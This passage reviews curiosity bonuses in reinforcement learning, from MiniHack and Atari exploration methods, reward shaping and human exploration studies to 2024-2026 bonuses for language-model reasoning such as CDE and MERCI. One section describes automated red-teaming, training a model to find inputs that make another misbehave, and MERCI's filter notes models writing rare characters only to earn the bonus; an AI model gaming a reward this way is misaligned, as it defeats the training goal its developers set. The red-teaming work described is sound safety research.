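Positions and messages are hand-picked features, so the researchers next tested bonuses that don't need such features. On 16 MiniHack tasks, they combined E3B with each of three lifelong bonuses, both by adding and by multiplying. None of the sums was meaningfully better than E3B alone. Multiplying E3B by RND or by NovelD's bonus raised the median score by a large, statistically significant amount and set a new record on these tasks.

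They explain that the lifelong bonus shrinks during training, while the episodic bonus resets every episode. Suppose two rooms are both new this episode, with an episodic bonus of 1 each, and late in training their lifelong bonuses are 0.02 and 0.01. Adding the bonuses gives 1.02 and 1.01, so the agent has almost no reason to prefer the room it has explored less. Multiplying them gives 0.02 and 0.01, so the bonus for that room is still twice as large.

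The product also fades as the agent explores more, which Caron and colleagues recommend, but the sum never fades. Never Give Up loses this advantage because its clipped factor prevents the lifelong term from shrinking the bonus below its episodic value.

The product did less well with images as input. In Habitat, the simulator of building interiors, E3B × RND explored more than RND but less than E3B alone. On Montezuma's Revenge, it nearly matched RND. The argument for the product is therefore that it works tolerably in many environments, which is useful when the designer can't tell in advance how much the environments have in common. None of these experiments tested novelty multiplied by uncertainty.

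### Combining the two without multiplying

Most surprise bonuses reward only the size of a prediction error. Le, Do and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Surprise*, reward new kinds of surprise instead. They keep the error as a list of numbers, and a memory network tries to reconstruct the list from surprises it has met before. The agent earns the reconstruction error:

bonus = ‖reconstructed surprise − actual surprise‖

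The bonus should be small when either surprise or novelty is missing, as it would be if the two were multiplied. The network can easily reconstruct the zero surprise of a perfectly predicted event, as well as a large surprise of a familiar kind. The surprises from static have no pattern, but the network can learn to reconstruct them by copying its input straight to its output.

The test was a 3D maze where the agent could switch on a screen of white noise at any time. Adding the memory to RND improved its performance by about 25 per cent. RND with the memory was the only curiosity bonus in the comparison to beat an agent without one, and the margin was small, at about 0.9 to 0.85. The memory reduced the harm from noise, but curiosity wasn't of much use in this maze to begin with.

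CIG (Conditional Information Gain) starts from ensemble disagreement and corrects it for repetition. Plan2Explore scores each step of an imagined sequence, or rollout, separately. If the agent imagines staying at one puzzling junction for 15 steps, it earns the junction's disagreement 15 times, although the first visit would teach it most of what there is to learn. Joseph, Fechner and colleagues (2026), in *CIG*, subtract what earlier steps in the same rollout have already probed:

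bonus = log(disagreement + noise level − overlap with earlier steps)

The program estimates the noise level from the ensemble's average error on its training data. The overlap depends on whether the same models err in the same direction at both steps. If model A predicts a high value and model B a low one at two different steps, the outcome at the first step will already suggest which model to trust at the second. For the second step of a rollout, the overlap is k² ÷ (first disagreement + noise level), where k measures how closely the two disagreements match. With both disagreements at 1 and a noise level of 0.1, the results are:

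| Second step | k | Overlap | Inside the logarithm | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to the first | 0 | 0 | 1.10 | 0.10 |
| Partly related | 0.5 | 0.23 | 0.87 | −0.14 |
| Exact repeat | 1 | 0.91 | 0.19 | −1.66 |

Disagreement alone would give all three the same bonus. The negative values are harmless because all rollouts have the same length and only the differences between them matter.

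The formula has to simplify the information gain of a whole rollout because an ensemble of five models can represent at most log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits, of uncertainty about which model is right. A single imagined step might use up all 2.3 bits and leave no reward for the other 14 steps. Joseph and colleagues avoid this by summarizing the relation between any two steps in a single number, k, but their score is then no longer guaranteed to be an upper bound on the information gain. When they removed this simplification in a maze task, the agent stopped reaching new areas early in training. Without the subtraction, it still learned, but more slowly.

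### Testing the literal product

Joseph and colleagues compared CIG with six other methods, including E3B × Plan2Explore, which multiplies episodic novelty by ensemble disagreement, a measure of uncertainty. All the agents used the DreamerV2 world model and received no task reward. They ran each method five times on each of twelve tasks.

Six of the tasks were grid puzzles: a chain of seven rooms (MultiRoom), a locked room whose key lies in another room (KeyCorridor), and a maze with locked doors, hidden keys and balls in the way (ObstructedMaze), each with and without noise. The other six used simulated robots. A four-legged robot explored a maze (AntMaze), and a robot arm pressed the buttons of a puzzle with 512 configurations, each with and without noise. The arm also moved three cubes in one task and handled a drawer, a window and other objects in another. In the noisy versions, one of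 the agent's actions randomly changed colours in the image.

CIG had the best overall score. The product scored below disagreement alone overall, but the comparison between them varied by task:

- **Product worse than disagreement alone:** MultiRoom and KeyCorridor without noise, all three grid puzzles with noise, and the cubes.
- **Product better than disagreement alone:** AntMaze and the button puzzle, each with and without noise.

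On the noisy grid puzzles, agents using the product of novelty and disagreement solved almost nothing, while agents using disagreement alone still succeeded some of the time. This is surprising because disagreement should be close to zero for random colours, which should keep the product low too.

One possible reason is that a large difference in novelty can outweigh a difference in uncertainty. Suppose the agent is in a room that it has already looked around this episode. An untried door there has an episodic novelty of 0.05 and an uncertainty of 0.8, for a product of 0.04. The random screen in the opening table has a product of 0.045, so the agent watches the screen, although disagreement alone would have scored the door 16 times as high. A noise-resistant product therefore needs an uncertainty term that resists noise, but such a term is not enough by itself. E3B is especially likely to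 produce a large difference in novelty, since its features, like ICM's, tend to record colours that the agent's own actions change. Joseph and colleagues make a related point about well-explored corridors: E3B may rate two of them as very different, and then only a low disagreement keeps the product small. They did not test whether differences in novelty explain the failures with noise.

On the noisy button puzzle, by contrast, the product reached more configurations than any other method, including CIG, and more than it had reached without noise. Joseph and colleagues have no clear explanation. Pressing the centre button changed the colours and also made a move in the puzzle, so an attraction to the noise might have kept the arm pressing buttons. But ICM should have had the same attraction, and its coverage fell.

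Novelty alone was a poor guide in these tasks. On the grid puzzles, E3B and APT, which rewards varied observations, spread their visits most evenly over the grid, but E3B had among the fewest successes. APT solved the noiseless ObstructedMaze about twice as often as CIG but did no better than CIG on the other five. On the button puzzle without noise, APT reached about as many configurations as CIG but needed roughly ten times as many button presses.

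The results come from a single model-based set-up with imagined rollouts of only 15 steps. That puts E3B at a disadvantage, because it was meant for long episodes with much more history to compare against. Henaff and colleagues used real episodes and found that multiplying E3B by RND helped. The conflict could come from the rollout length or from using disagreement instead of RND. Joseph and colleagues did not test E3B × RND, which might have settled it. They also ran the other methods with their published settings, without further tuning, so a better-tuned product might have done better.

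### Novelty and uncertainty in human choices

In a product score, uncertainty never makes a novel option less attractive, but for adults it often does. *Novelty and uncertainty interact to regulate the balance between exploration and exploitation* (Cockburn, Man and colleagues, 2021 preprint; published in *Neuron* in 2022) reports a study in which 32 people played slot machines in 20 imaginary casinos. Each casino had some machines that the players had seen before and some new ones. The odds were reset in every casino, so a familiar machine could be as uncertain as a new one. The researchers measured uncertainty by the variance of the estimated chance of winning, which is 0.083 for a machine that the player hasn't tried in that casino and 0.036 after two wins and two losses.

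When two machines had about the same expected payout, players preferred the more novel one and avoided the more uncertain one. At the start of a casino visit, they were split about evenly between seeking and avoiding uncertainty. They avoided it more as the visit went on, which makes sense because they had less time left to use what they learned. Novel machines became more attractive over the same period, even though new machines are also uncertain.

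Cockburn and colleagues explain this with a model in which novelty raises the payout a player expects and also weakens the effect of uncertainty. A product score gets the direction of this interaction wrong, because novelty strengthens the effect of uncertainty. An increase of 0.1 in uncertainty adds 0.09 to the score if novelty is 0.9, but only 0.01 if novelty is 0.1.

Nussenbaum, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Novelty and uncertainty differentially drive exploration across development*, gave a similar task to 122 people aged 8 to 27, who searched for coins that creatures had hidden. When two hiding places had nearly the same expected value, the participants chose as follows:

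| Age group | Chose the more novel option | Chose the more uncertain option |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 59.1% | 52.7% |
| Adolescents | 59.1% | 48.9% |
| Adults | 58.3% | 41.9% |

Preference for novelty hardly changed with age, while aversion to uncertainty grew. Children took longer to choose uncertain options, so they noticed the uncertainty, but it had no significant effect on what they chose. Children in this study therefore explored more than adults because they were less averse to uncertainty, not because they liked novelty more. *Perceptual Novelty Drives Early Exploration in a Bottom‐Up Manner* reports that novelty influences even four- to six-year-olds when uncertainty is not a factor.

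The uncertainty in the slot machine and coin tasks is about rewards, whereas Plan2Explore's disagreement is about how the world behaves. *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments* (Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a third experiment, closer to the noisy-TV problem, in which people searched for money in a network of 61 images. Fifty images formed a region where most moves led to a random image and none led directly to a reward. The researchers told participants there were three prizes, worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs, but made two of them almost impossible to reach.

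People who had found only the 2-franc prize kept going back to the random region, and their searches did not get shorter over the next four rounds. They had good reason to keep looking for a larger prize, but an agent seeking information gain would have explored the region less as it learned how the region worked. Even some people who had found the 4-franc prize kept exploring the region. A model based on novelty fitted the participants' choices better than models based on surprise or information gain.

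## How a bonus changes the behaviour an agent ends up with

### A small bonus that never runs out

A curiosity bonus can be a hundredth of the size of the task reward and still replace the task. Suppose an agent stands at a screen where it earns a bonus of 0.01 at every step. A task reward of 1 lies ten steps away, and collecting it ends the episode. With a discount factor of 0.99, the two options are worth:

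staying = 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.99² + … = 0.01 ÷ (1 − 0.99) = 1.0

leaving = 1 × 0.99¹⁰ = 0.904

More training won't make the agent leave, because staying is the best policy for the combined reward. An agent can stay in front of a television for the same reason.

Delaying a reward worth 0.904 by one step reduces its value by 1 per cent, or about 0.009, so the agent does better to wait as long as the next bonus is larger than that. If the bonus instead starts ten times higher but fades, so that the nth step at the screen earns 0.1/√n, it drops below 0.00904 at the 123rd step. The agent then leaves for the task reward, having collected 122 bonuses. This fading bonus only delays the task, even though it starts out larger than the lasting bonus that prevents it. Clipping the bonus at a maximum size, as some designers do when training language models, wouldn't make the agent leave the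 lasting bonus unless the maximum were below 0.009.

A higher discount factor makes the problem worse. At 0.999, each step of waiting reduces the value of the later reward by only about a tenth as much, so a bonus of 0.001 per step is enough to keep the agent at the screen.

Episodic bonuses and bonuses for failing to predict random outcomes don't run out, so an agent may still take detours to collect them after thousands of episodes.

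### When added reward leaves the best policy unchanged

Researchers met this problem before deep networks. In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't punish it for riding away, and it rode in circles around the starting point.

*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) illustrates the mistake with a short row of places. Every step gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and the designer adds a bonus of 3 for each step forward. A step forward then gives 2 and a step back gives −1, so going forward and back gives a net reward of 1. Without discounting, an agent that repeats this forever collects more than the 100 at the goal.

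Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of added reward that avoids this. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and the agent earns

added reward = γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

If the potential rises by 3 with each place in the row, the agent gains 3 extra for a step forward and loses 3 for a step back. A round trip now earns nothing extra, and the agent still loses 2 by making it.

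The same cancellation works with discounting. For two steps, from A to B to C, the added rewards are

γΦ(B) − Φ(A) + γ × (γΦ(C) − Φ(B)) = γ²Φ(C) − Φ(A)

The terms for B cancel. On an endless path, the last term shrinks to zero, leaving only −Φ(A). That number is the same for every action available at A, so it can't change which action is best. If episodes end, the designer also has to set the potential to zero at the end, or the agent could gain by choosing where to finish.

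The screen's bonus can take this form too. Staying earns 0.01 per step if the screen's potential Φ satisfies 0.99Φ − Φ = 0.01, which gives Φ = −1. If the potential is zero everywhere else, leaving the screen immediately earns a bonus of 0 − (−1) = 1, the same as the total for staying forever. Leaving is then worth 1.904 in total, including the task reward, while staying is worth 1.0, so the agent goes to the task reward.

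Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further knowledge of the environment, any added reward that isn't potential-based may lead to a worse policy. Wiewiora later proved, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, that an agent with potential-based rewards learns exactly as if the potentials had been added to its initial value estimates. The added reward therefore works as a hint about where to go, without giving the agent a new goal.

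Ordinary curiosity bonuses don't meet the condition. An agent earns a bonus for entering an unfamiliar room but loses nothing when it leaves. NovelD's bonus is never negative, even though its formula looks like a difference of potentials. The bonus for a room also changes with experience, whereas Ng and colleagues' potential is a fixed number for each state.

### Taking the bonus back

*Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) extended the proof to potentials that depend on the agent's whole history. In its method, PBIM, the agent receives bonuses as usual until the last step of the episode, when they are all subtracted from its reward, each scaled up to offset discounting. With a discount factor of 0.99, a bonus of 1 received ten steps before the end is subtracted as 1 ÷ 0.99¹⁰, or about 1.11.

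A bonus doesn't change which actions are best if later deductions cancel it out before the episode ends. At any point in the episode, the agent can no longer change the deductions for past bonuses, and later deductions will cancel any future bonuses. The proof requires episodes that end and a bonus that doesn't depend on the agent's later actions. ICM and RND satisfy the second requirement, but empowerment doesn't.

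A bonus that is always cancelled by a later charge can still help, because the agent learns about the bonus first. Forbes and colleagues put the charge at the end partly to make it hard for the agent to discover. The bonus therefore helps only while the agent is still learning, before the guarantee applies.

They tested PBIM in a small grid where the agent has to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. The bonus was a count bonus that reset every episode. These are the results for the setting in which it most often changed the best policy:

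| Reward | Training steps needed | Steps per episode afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Task only | Never solved | 635 |
| Task + plain bonus | 6.07 million | 62 |
| Task + PBIM | Never solved | 635 |
| Task + PBIM, average bonus subtracted | 1.26 million | 51 |

The agent with the plain bonus learned the task but took 11 more steps than the best agent, which is consistent with lasting detours. Subtracting the average bonus was essential because otherwise nearly every step earns a reward and the last step brings a very large penalty, so the agent first learns to avoid the places where episodes end, including the goal. With the weakest bonus, the plain version learned faster than PBIM, and the agent with no bonus ended up taking the shortest route.

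### Why the guarantees failed on a hard game

In long episodes, the final penalty that cancels earlier bonuses can become very large. With a discount factor of 0.99, a bonus of 1 earned 1,000 steps before the end adds about 23,000 to the penalty. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested potential-based intrinsic motivation (PBIM) with random network distillation (RND) on Montezuma's Revenge, and the agent never scored a point.

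They also tested two other methods that preserve the best policy, but that guarantee is of little use in a game where the agent is still far from finding the policy. The first, from *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024), takes each bonus back after a fixed delay instead of at the end. The shortest delay, one step, worked best, but the agent still scored significantly less than with plain RND. The second, PIES, reduces the bonus's weight to zero by the middle of training. Its scores were good at first, but they fell sharply as the weight approached zero and never recovered.

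Forbes and colleagues therefore designed a method, ADOPS, that changes the bonus only when it would make the agent prefer an action with less task reward. Suppose the agent currently goes left, which is worth 0.9 in task reward and nothing in bonuses, while going right is worth 0.8 in task reward. If going right also brings bonuses worth 0.05, the total is 0.85 and ADOPS does nothing. If the bonuses are worth 0.3, the total is 1.1, and ADOPS reduces the bonuses until the total is just below 0.9. The agent can keep receiving bonuses throughout training, and the method works even if episodes never end or the bonus depends on later actions.

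The correction needs good estimates of future task reward, which an agent lacks early in training. The most successful version introduced the correction gradually. Over 20 runs on Montezuma's Revenge, the only game tested, this version scored higher than plain RND, and the difference was statistically significant, though not overwhelmingly so (p = 0.038).

### Lowering the bonus when it costs task reward

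Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, adjust the bonus's weight during training. Their method, EIPO, trains one policy on task reward alone and a second, curious policy on task reward plus the bonus. It requires the curious policy to earn as much task reward as the best task-only policy. Since nobody knows how much that is, EIPO uses the task-only policy it has trained so far as a stand-in:

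reward for the curious policy = (1 + α) × extrinsic reward + bonus

1. The two policies take turns acting, and both learn from the experience.
2. If the curious policy earns less task reward than the task-only policy, EIPO raises α, so the bonus counts for less.
3. If the curious policy earns more, EIPO lowers α.

The bonus has half as much weight relative to the task reward at α = 1 as at α = 0, and a quarter as much at α = 3.

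Chen and colleagues first built a small map with a lasting distraction. The agent earned a reward of 1 for each step it spent at a goal at the top. Objects in a corridor at the bottom moved to random positions every episode, so they kept producing RND bonuses. The RND agent did worse than an agent with no bonus, and EIPO did better than both. EIPO lowered α for about the first half million frames, then raised it after the agent had found the goal.

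The next experiment covered 61 Atari games, with at least five runs per method on each. The measure was the probability that one method beats another on a game, so 0.5 means no difference.

| Comparison | Probability |
|---|---|
| RND beats task reward only | 0.49 |
| EIPO with RND beats task reward only | 0.65 |
| EIPO with RND beats RND with a steadily shrinking weight | 0.59 |

The first result agrees with Taïga and colleagues' finding that bonuses help on some games and hurt on others. On the games where RND helped, EIPO's average was slightly higher than RND's, but the difference was well within the margin of error. Chen and colleagues also tried several fixed weights on a handful of games, and no single weight worked well on all of them. In most games α rose during training, but in some, such as Carnival, it fell, which a fixed schedule for reducing the bonus would not have allowed.

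These results are from 2022 and come mostly from tests with one bonus, RND. With ICM instead, the gains were less consistent. EIPO also hasn't been proven to preserve the best policy, because it compares the curious policy only with the task-only policy it has found so far. Like the shaping methods, it protects only what the task reward measures. If an agent keeps returning to dangerous objects without lowering its score, EIPO doesn't reduce the bonus.

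### When the bonus is spent too soon

A fading bonus can make an agent abandon places it hasn't finished exploring. Suppose the agent starts between two long corridors, explores half of the left one, and then happens to turn to the right one. When it finishes the right corridor, the far half of the left one is still unexplored, but no trail of bonuses leads there because the agent has used up those in the near half. *Go-Explore* (2019) calls this detachment. According to the survey *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2022), it happens when the remaining bonus is far away and the agent's network has forgotten how to get there.

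The second problem, derailment, affects an agent that would benefit from returning to a place it has already reached. Most agents explore by acting partly at random, and these random moves can take them off the route back. If the route takes 100 exact moves and the agent gets 5 per cent of its moves wrong, it succeeds about once in 170 attempts (0.95¹⁰⁰).

Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020), in *First return, then explore*, address both problems by storing places outside the network:

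1. The program keeps an archive of the places the agent has reached and the best route to each. It groups similar screens into one "cell".
2. It picks a cell, favouring promising ones.
3. It returns the agent there without exploring on the way, usually by restoring a saved state of the simulator.
4. The agent explores from there, often with random actions.
5. The program adds any new cells to the archive, and replaces old routes with better ones.

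A second phase then trains a policy on the routes with high task scores, using a randomized version of the game so that the policy doesn't depend on one exact sequence of moves. Novelty determines what enters the archive, so curiosity still affects the training data, but the final policy isn't trained to maximise novelty.

With sticky actions, Go-Explore averaged 43,791 points on Montezuma's Revenge, where the previous best was 11,618, and 6,954 on Pitfall!, where earlier agents had scored nothing. When the researchers defined cells by game information such as room number and position, its average on Montezuma's Revenge rose to about 1.7 million.

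Ecoffet and colleagues also compared Go-Explore directly with a count bonus, using a simulated robot arm that earned a reward only for putting an object on a particular shelf. The agent with the bonus, which was based on the same cells as Go-Explore, found no reward in a billion frames, 50 times as much experience as Go-Explore's exploration phase used. It earned bonuses for touching the object but never learned to grasp it reliably, which Ecoffet and colleagues attribute to derailment. Go-Explore had the advantage of restoring saved states, which is impossible for a physical robot. They also describe a version that learns a policy for returning to earlier states.

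In *First Go, then Post-Explore*, Yang, Moerland and colleagues (2022) tested one part of the method, exploration after the return, by switching it on and off in the same algorithm. Agents reached more varied states and performed better with it on.

### The bonus also depends on the task reward

The same bonus can help or hurt depending on what the agent learns from the task reward. In *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026) tested six network designs, five of them with memory, each with E3B, NovelD or no bonus. They ran each combination ten times in three environments.

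In one of these, MysteryPath, an invisible path crosses a grid. A step off the path sends the agent back, but the path stays the same throughout the episode, so the agent has to find it by trial and error and remember it. The researchers changed only the task reward and measured how often the trained agents succeeded. The table covers two of the memory designs, GRU, which is a standard design, and RetNet, which is newer.

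| Task reward | RetNet, no bonus | RetNet + E3B | RetNet + NovelD | GRU, no bonus | GRU + E3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for success | 16% | 56% | 53% | 14% | 18% |
| Also 0.1 for progress along the path | 75% | 61% | 78% | 31% | 18% |
| Also a tiny reward for revisiting known squares | 7% | 55% | 53% | 3% | 18% |
| Also a small penalty for each step off the path | 0% | 55% | 57% | 0% | 17% |

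Finding more of the path helps an agent little if it can't remember the path. When the task rewarded only success, adding the E3B bonus raised RetNet's success rate by 40 percentage points and GRU's by only 4. The success rate of the network without memory fell from 6 per cent to almost zero.

Rewarding progress made E3B harmful for both networks in the table, because the task reward already provided the guidance the agent needed. Frequent reward alone didn't have this effect, since both bonuses still helped when the agent was rewarded for revisiting squares, a reward that was also frequent but gave no useful guidance. The revisiting reward was so small that collecting it forever would be worth only about 0.16, compared with 1 for success. It left the best policy unchanged, but RetNet's success rate without a bonus still fell from 16 to 7 per cent. An added reward can therefore trap an agent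 during learning even when its discounted total is too small to change the best policy.

The pattern differed in the other environments. In a maze where the agent had to find and remember a single cue, E3B raised the GRU agent's score from 50 per cent (chance) to 92 per cent. Neither bonus made much difference in a task of repeating a fixed sequence of symbols, where there was nothing to explore. All three environments are small, and the experiments used one learning algorithm and only episodic bonuses.

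MysteryPath penalised agents 1/128 for each step off the path. Malegaonkar and colleagues say this leaves the best policy unchanged because the agent can avoid such steps. Without a bonus, however, every network learned to stay on squares it knew to be safe until time ran out. Both bonuses got the agents exploring again, even though NovelD's was only 0.3 times the penalty, compared with 2.6 times for E3B's. A small penalty meant to discourage risky steps may therefore not work even if it is larger than the curiosity bonus.

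## 2024 to 2026: curiosity bonuses in language models

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In reinforcement learning, the model is the policy, the text so far is the state, and each token is an action. The model has no physical or simulated space to move through, so a curiosity bonus usually rewards it for writing something unusual.

### Looking for faults before release

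Before releasing a language model, developers search for inputs that make it misbehave, a practice called red-teaming. They can automate the search by training a second model to write test inputs and rewarding it whenever the first model responds badly. The second model tends to find a few inputs that work and then repeat variations of them, so the search reveals only a few faults. In *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024), Hong and colleagues added a reward for test inputs that differed from earlier ones. This widened the range of faults found, and the tests remained at least as effective.

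Later that year, Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI combined a novelty reward with explicit goals in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*. A language model first lists many kinds of fault to look for. The test-writing model then earns rewards for finding each kind and for differing from its own past attempts. Because the list sets the targets, the novelty reward only changes how the model searches for them.

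### Why training on checkable answers narrows a model

The same kind of repetition appears when developers train models to solve problems. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model answers a problem, such as a maths question, and a program compares the final answer with the known solution. The model receives one reward at the end of an answer that may be thousands of tokens long.

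A common algorithm for this is GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization). For each problem the model writes a group of answers, often eight, and GRPO scores each against the rest of the group:

advantage = (reward − group's average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. If a correct answer gets a reward of 1, a wrong one gets 0, and two of the eight are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing, just as the agent in the corridor learns nothing if it never reaches the end.

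Suppose a model solves a problem by algebra in 30 per cent of its answers and by geometry in 1 per cent. A group of eight answers includes a successful algebraic one 94 per cent of the time and a successful geometric one only 8 per cent. Training therefore reinforces the algebra repeatedly, and because probabilities add up to 1, the other answers become less likely. The geometry may disappear, even if it is the only method that would work on some later problem. Researchers call this loss of variety entropy collapse, because entropy measures how widely the model spreads its choices.

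Two scores help reveal the loss. Mean@k is the average success rate over k attempts at each problem, and pass@k is the share of problems that the model solves at least once in k attempts. A model that solves each of ten problems 10 per cent of the time has a mean@16 of 10 per cent and an expected pass@16 of 81 per cent. If training makes it solve five problems every time and the other five never, both scores become 50 per cent. Mean@16 rises because the model is more reliable on the first five problems, and pass@16 falls because it can no longer solve the others.

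Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) saw this in *Count Counts* when they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write database queries. On the Spider test, GRPO raised the accuracy of the model's single most likely answer from 69.0 to 74.7 per cent, but lowered pass@16 from 94.6 to 82.9 per cent. On six maths tests with another model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the average pass@k rose from 60.5 to 65.8 per cent after 120 training steps. By step 260 it had fallen to 61.6, while the average mean@k had risen only from 40.5 to 41.0. So the training can narrow a model if it goes on long enough, even when it doesn't at first.

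A simple remedy is an entropy bonus, which rewards the model for spreading its probability over more possible next tokens. In *CDE*, Dai, Song and colleagues (2025) point out that this bonus is the same whichever token the model then writes, so it can't specifically reward an unusual answer or penalize a confident mistake.

### CDE: a bonus for surprising answers

Dai and colleagues first tried a bonus based on counts. They turned each answer into a list of numbers, sorted the lists into buckets, and gave each answer a bonus of β/√n, where n was the number of answers already in its bucket. Most answers fell into the same bucket or neighbouring ones, so the counts hardly distinguished different lines of reasoning. Atari games had the opposite problem, because almost no image appeared twice.

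CDE (Curiosity-Driven Exploration), published in September 2025, instead takes its signals from the networks in training. The first signal comes from the actor, which is the model that writes the answers:

actor bonus = −average of log(probability that the model gave to each token it wrote)

If the model gave every token a probability of 0.9, the bonus is 0.11, and if it gave every token 0.5, the bonus is 0.69. A cap then ties the bonus to the task reward:

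total reward = task reward + ω × the smaller of (|task reward| ÷ 3) and (actor bonus)

The designer lowers the weight ω during training. With ω at 1, and task rewards of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, the totals are:

| Answer | Actor bonus | After the cap | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and familiar | 0.11 | 0.11 | 1.11 |
| Correct and unusual | 0.69 | 0.33 | 1.33 |
| Wrong and confident | 0.11 | 0.11 | −0.89 |
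| Wrong and unusual | 0.69 | 0.33 | −0.67 |

Unusual correct answers receive the highest reward and confident mistakes the lowest. The cap takes effect once the typical token has a probability below about 0.72, so the model gets no extra reward for writing even less likely text. The cap also ensures that every correct answer is rewarded more than every wrong one.

The cap is less protective when all the answers in a group are wrong, because GRPO uses only the differences between rewards within the group. Suppose four wrong answers are confident and four are unusual. The average reward is −0.78 and each reward is 0.11 from it, so dividing by the standard deviation gives the unusual answers an advantage of 1 and the confident ones −1. A group with four correct and four wrong answers has the same advantages. Reducing ω doesn't help unless it reaches zero, because the division cancels it. By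 these formulas, the model learns from its hardest problems to write unusual wrong answers. That may be useful exploration when no answer has been correct yet, but the model is then trained only on curiosity.

### Disagreement about how an answer will turn out

CDE's second signal needs a critic, a network that reads the problem and the answer so far and predicts the final reward. GRPO has no critic, but the older algorithm PPO does. Dai and colleagues gave the critic several output heads that make separate predictions, and used the standard deviation of those predictions as the bonus. If four heads predict 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the standard deviation is 0.22. CDE halves this and adds it to the token's advantage, capping the addition at a third of the advantage's size.

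They prove that, under simplifying assumptions, the heads' disagreement is proportional to a count-based bonus. In the proof, the heads disagree because each trains on a different random part of the data, and the predicted disagreement is zero if every head trains on all of it. Yet in the experiments, a critic with four heads did as well when every head had all the data (average score 48.5) as when each had half (48.4). The heads that shared all the data presumably disagreed for some other reason, such as their random starting weights, which is one of the ensemble failures Young warned about. Better evidence that the signal tracks familiarity is that the average disagreement fell during training and was lower on the training problems than on unseen maths and science questions.

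### What CDE gained

The experiments used one model, Qwen3-4B-Base, trained for 300 steps on a set of about 17,000 maths problems. These are its average success rates, in per cent:

| Training | MATH | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 87.3 | 63.6 | 20.8 | 21.0 | 48.2 |
| GRPO + actor bonus | 87.7 | 67.8 | 23.3 | 23.5 | 50.6 |
| PPO | 86.6 | 64.1 | 17.8 | 17.5 | 46.5 |
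| PPO + critic bonus, 16 heads | 88.3 | 65.0 | 20.5 | 20.0 | 48.6 |

The model averaged 9.2 before any of this training, so the bonus contributed a small part of the total improvement. The AIME is a mathematics competition with 30 problems in each year's test set, so the actor bonus added about three quarters of a solved problem per attempt. It also raised pass@16 on AIME 2024 from 41.9 to 48.5, or about two more problems solved. The tables have no error margins, and differences of this size could be partly luck.

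The schedule for ω mattered as much as the bonus. With a constant ω, the average was 48.2, the same as without a bonus, and the model's entropy kept fluctuating. Dai and colleagues got the best result by keeping ω high early in training and then removing the bonus abruptly. This fits the earlier finding that a lasting bonus can interfere with an agent's task. The critic bonus worked with a constant weight, probably because the disagreement was shrinking.

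The actor bonus also kept the model's confidence useful as a sign of whether its answers were correct. Early in ordinary GRPO training, the model gave its correct answers higher probabilities than its wrong ones, but this difference gradually disappeared. With the bonus, the difference lasted throughout training.

### MERCI: counting by flipping coins

Zhang and colleagues returned to count-based bonuses in October 2025 with MERCI (Motivating Exploration in LLM Reasoning with Count-based Intrinsic Rewards). It uses the coin-flipping method that had outperformed RND on a noisier version of Montezuma's Revenge.

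Each time the model reaches a state, the program flips 20 coins, writing 1 for heads and −1 for tails. A second network, built on a copy of the language model, learns to predict the flips from the state. Since the flips are random, its best prediction for each coin is the average of all that coin's flips in that state. After one visit, that average is 1 or −1, so its square is 1. After four visits, it is 1 or −1 in two of the sixteen possible cases, 0.5 or −0.5 in eight, and 0 in six, so its square averages 1/4. After n visits, the squared prediction is about 1/n, and using 20 coins makes the estimate steadier. The network makes similar predictions for similar states, so the result is a pseudo-count.

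MERCI treats 1/n as the uncertainty, in the form of a variance, about the reward at each token. There is no other uncertainty to include, because adding a token to a text always gives the same new text. The variances along an answer add up, and the square root comes last. For 100 tokens with a variance of 1 each, this gives √100 = 10, whereas adding the 100 standard deviations would give 100 and greatly overstate the uncertainty. The working formula also divides by the length of the answer, so the model can't earn more just by writing more:

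bonus = √(sum of 1/n over the selected tokens ÷ number of tokens in the answer)

Three filters select the tokens:

1. The program keeps only the tokens with the highest values in each answer, the top 30 per cent for maths.
2. It drops isolated tokens and keeps runs of neighbouring ones.
3. It removes text unrelated to the problem, such as pointless repetition, unneeded computer code, and rare characters that the model writes only to earn the bonus.

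The program then compares the bonuses within each group and adds any above-average bonus to the advantage. The addition can increase a positive advantage or shrink a negative one by at most half. When every answer in a group is wrong, the advantages are all zero, so no bonus can be added. MERCI thus avoids rewarding unusual failures, unlike CDE's actor bonus. But its bonus also has no effect on problems that the model never solves, which are the ones curiosity bonuses were meant to help with.

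### What MERCI gained

The maths experiments used Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with GRPO and its successor DAPO as baselines. The table gives averages over six tests, in per cent.

| Training | Mean@k | Pass@k |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 40.5 | 65.8 |
| GRPO + MERCI | 42.2 | 67.4 |
| GRPO + MERCI without the third filter | 38.9 | 63.8 |
| DAPO | 42.2 | 66.9 |
| DAPO + MERCI | 44.9 | 69.0 |

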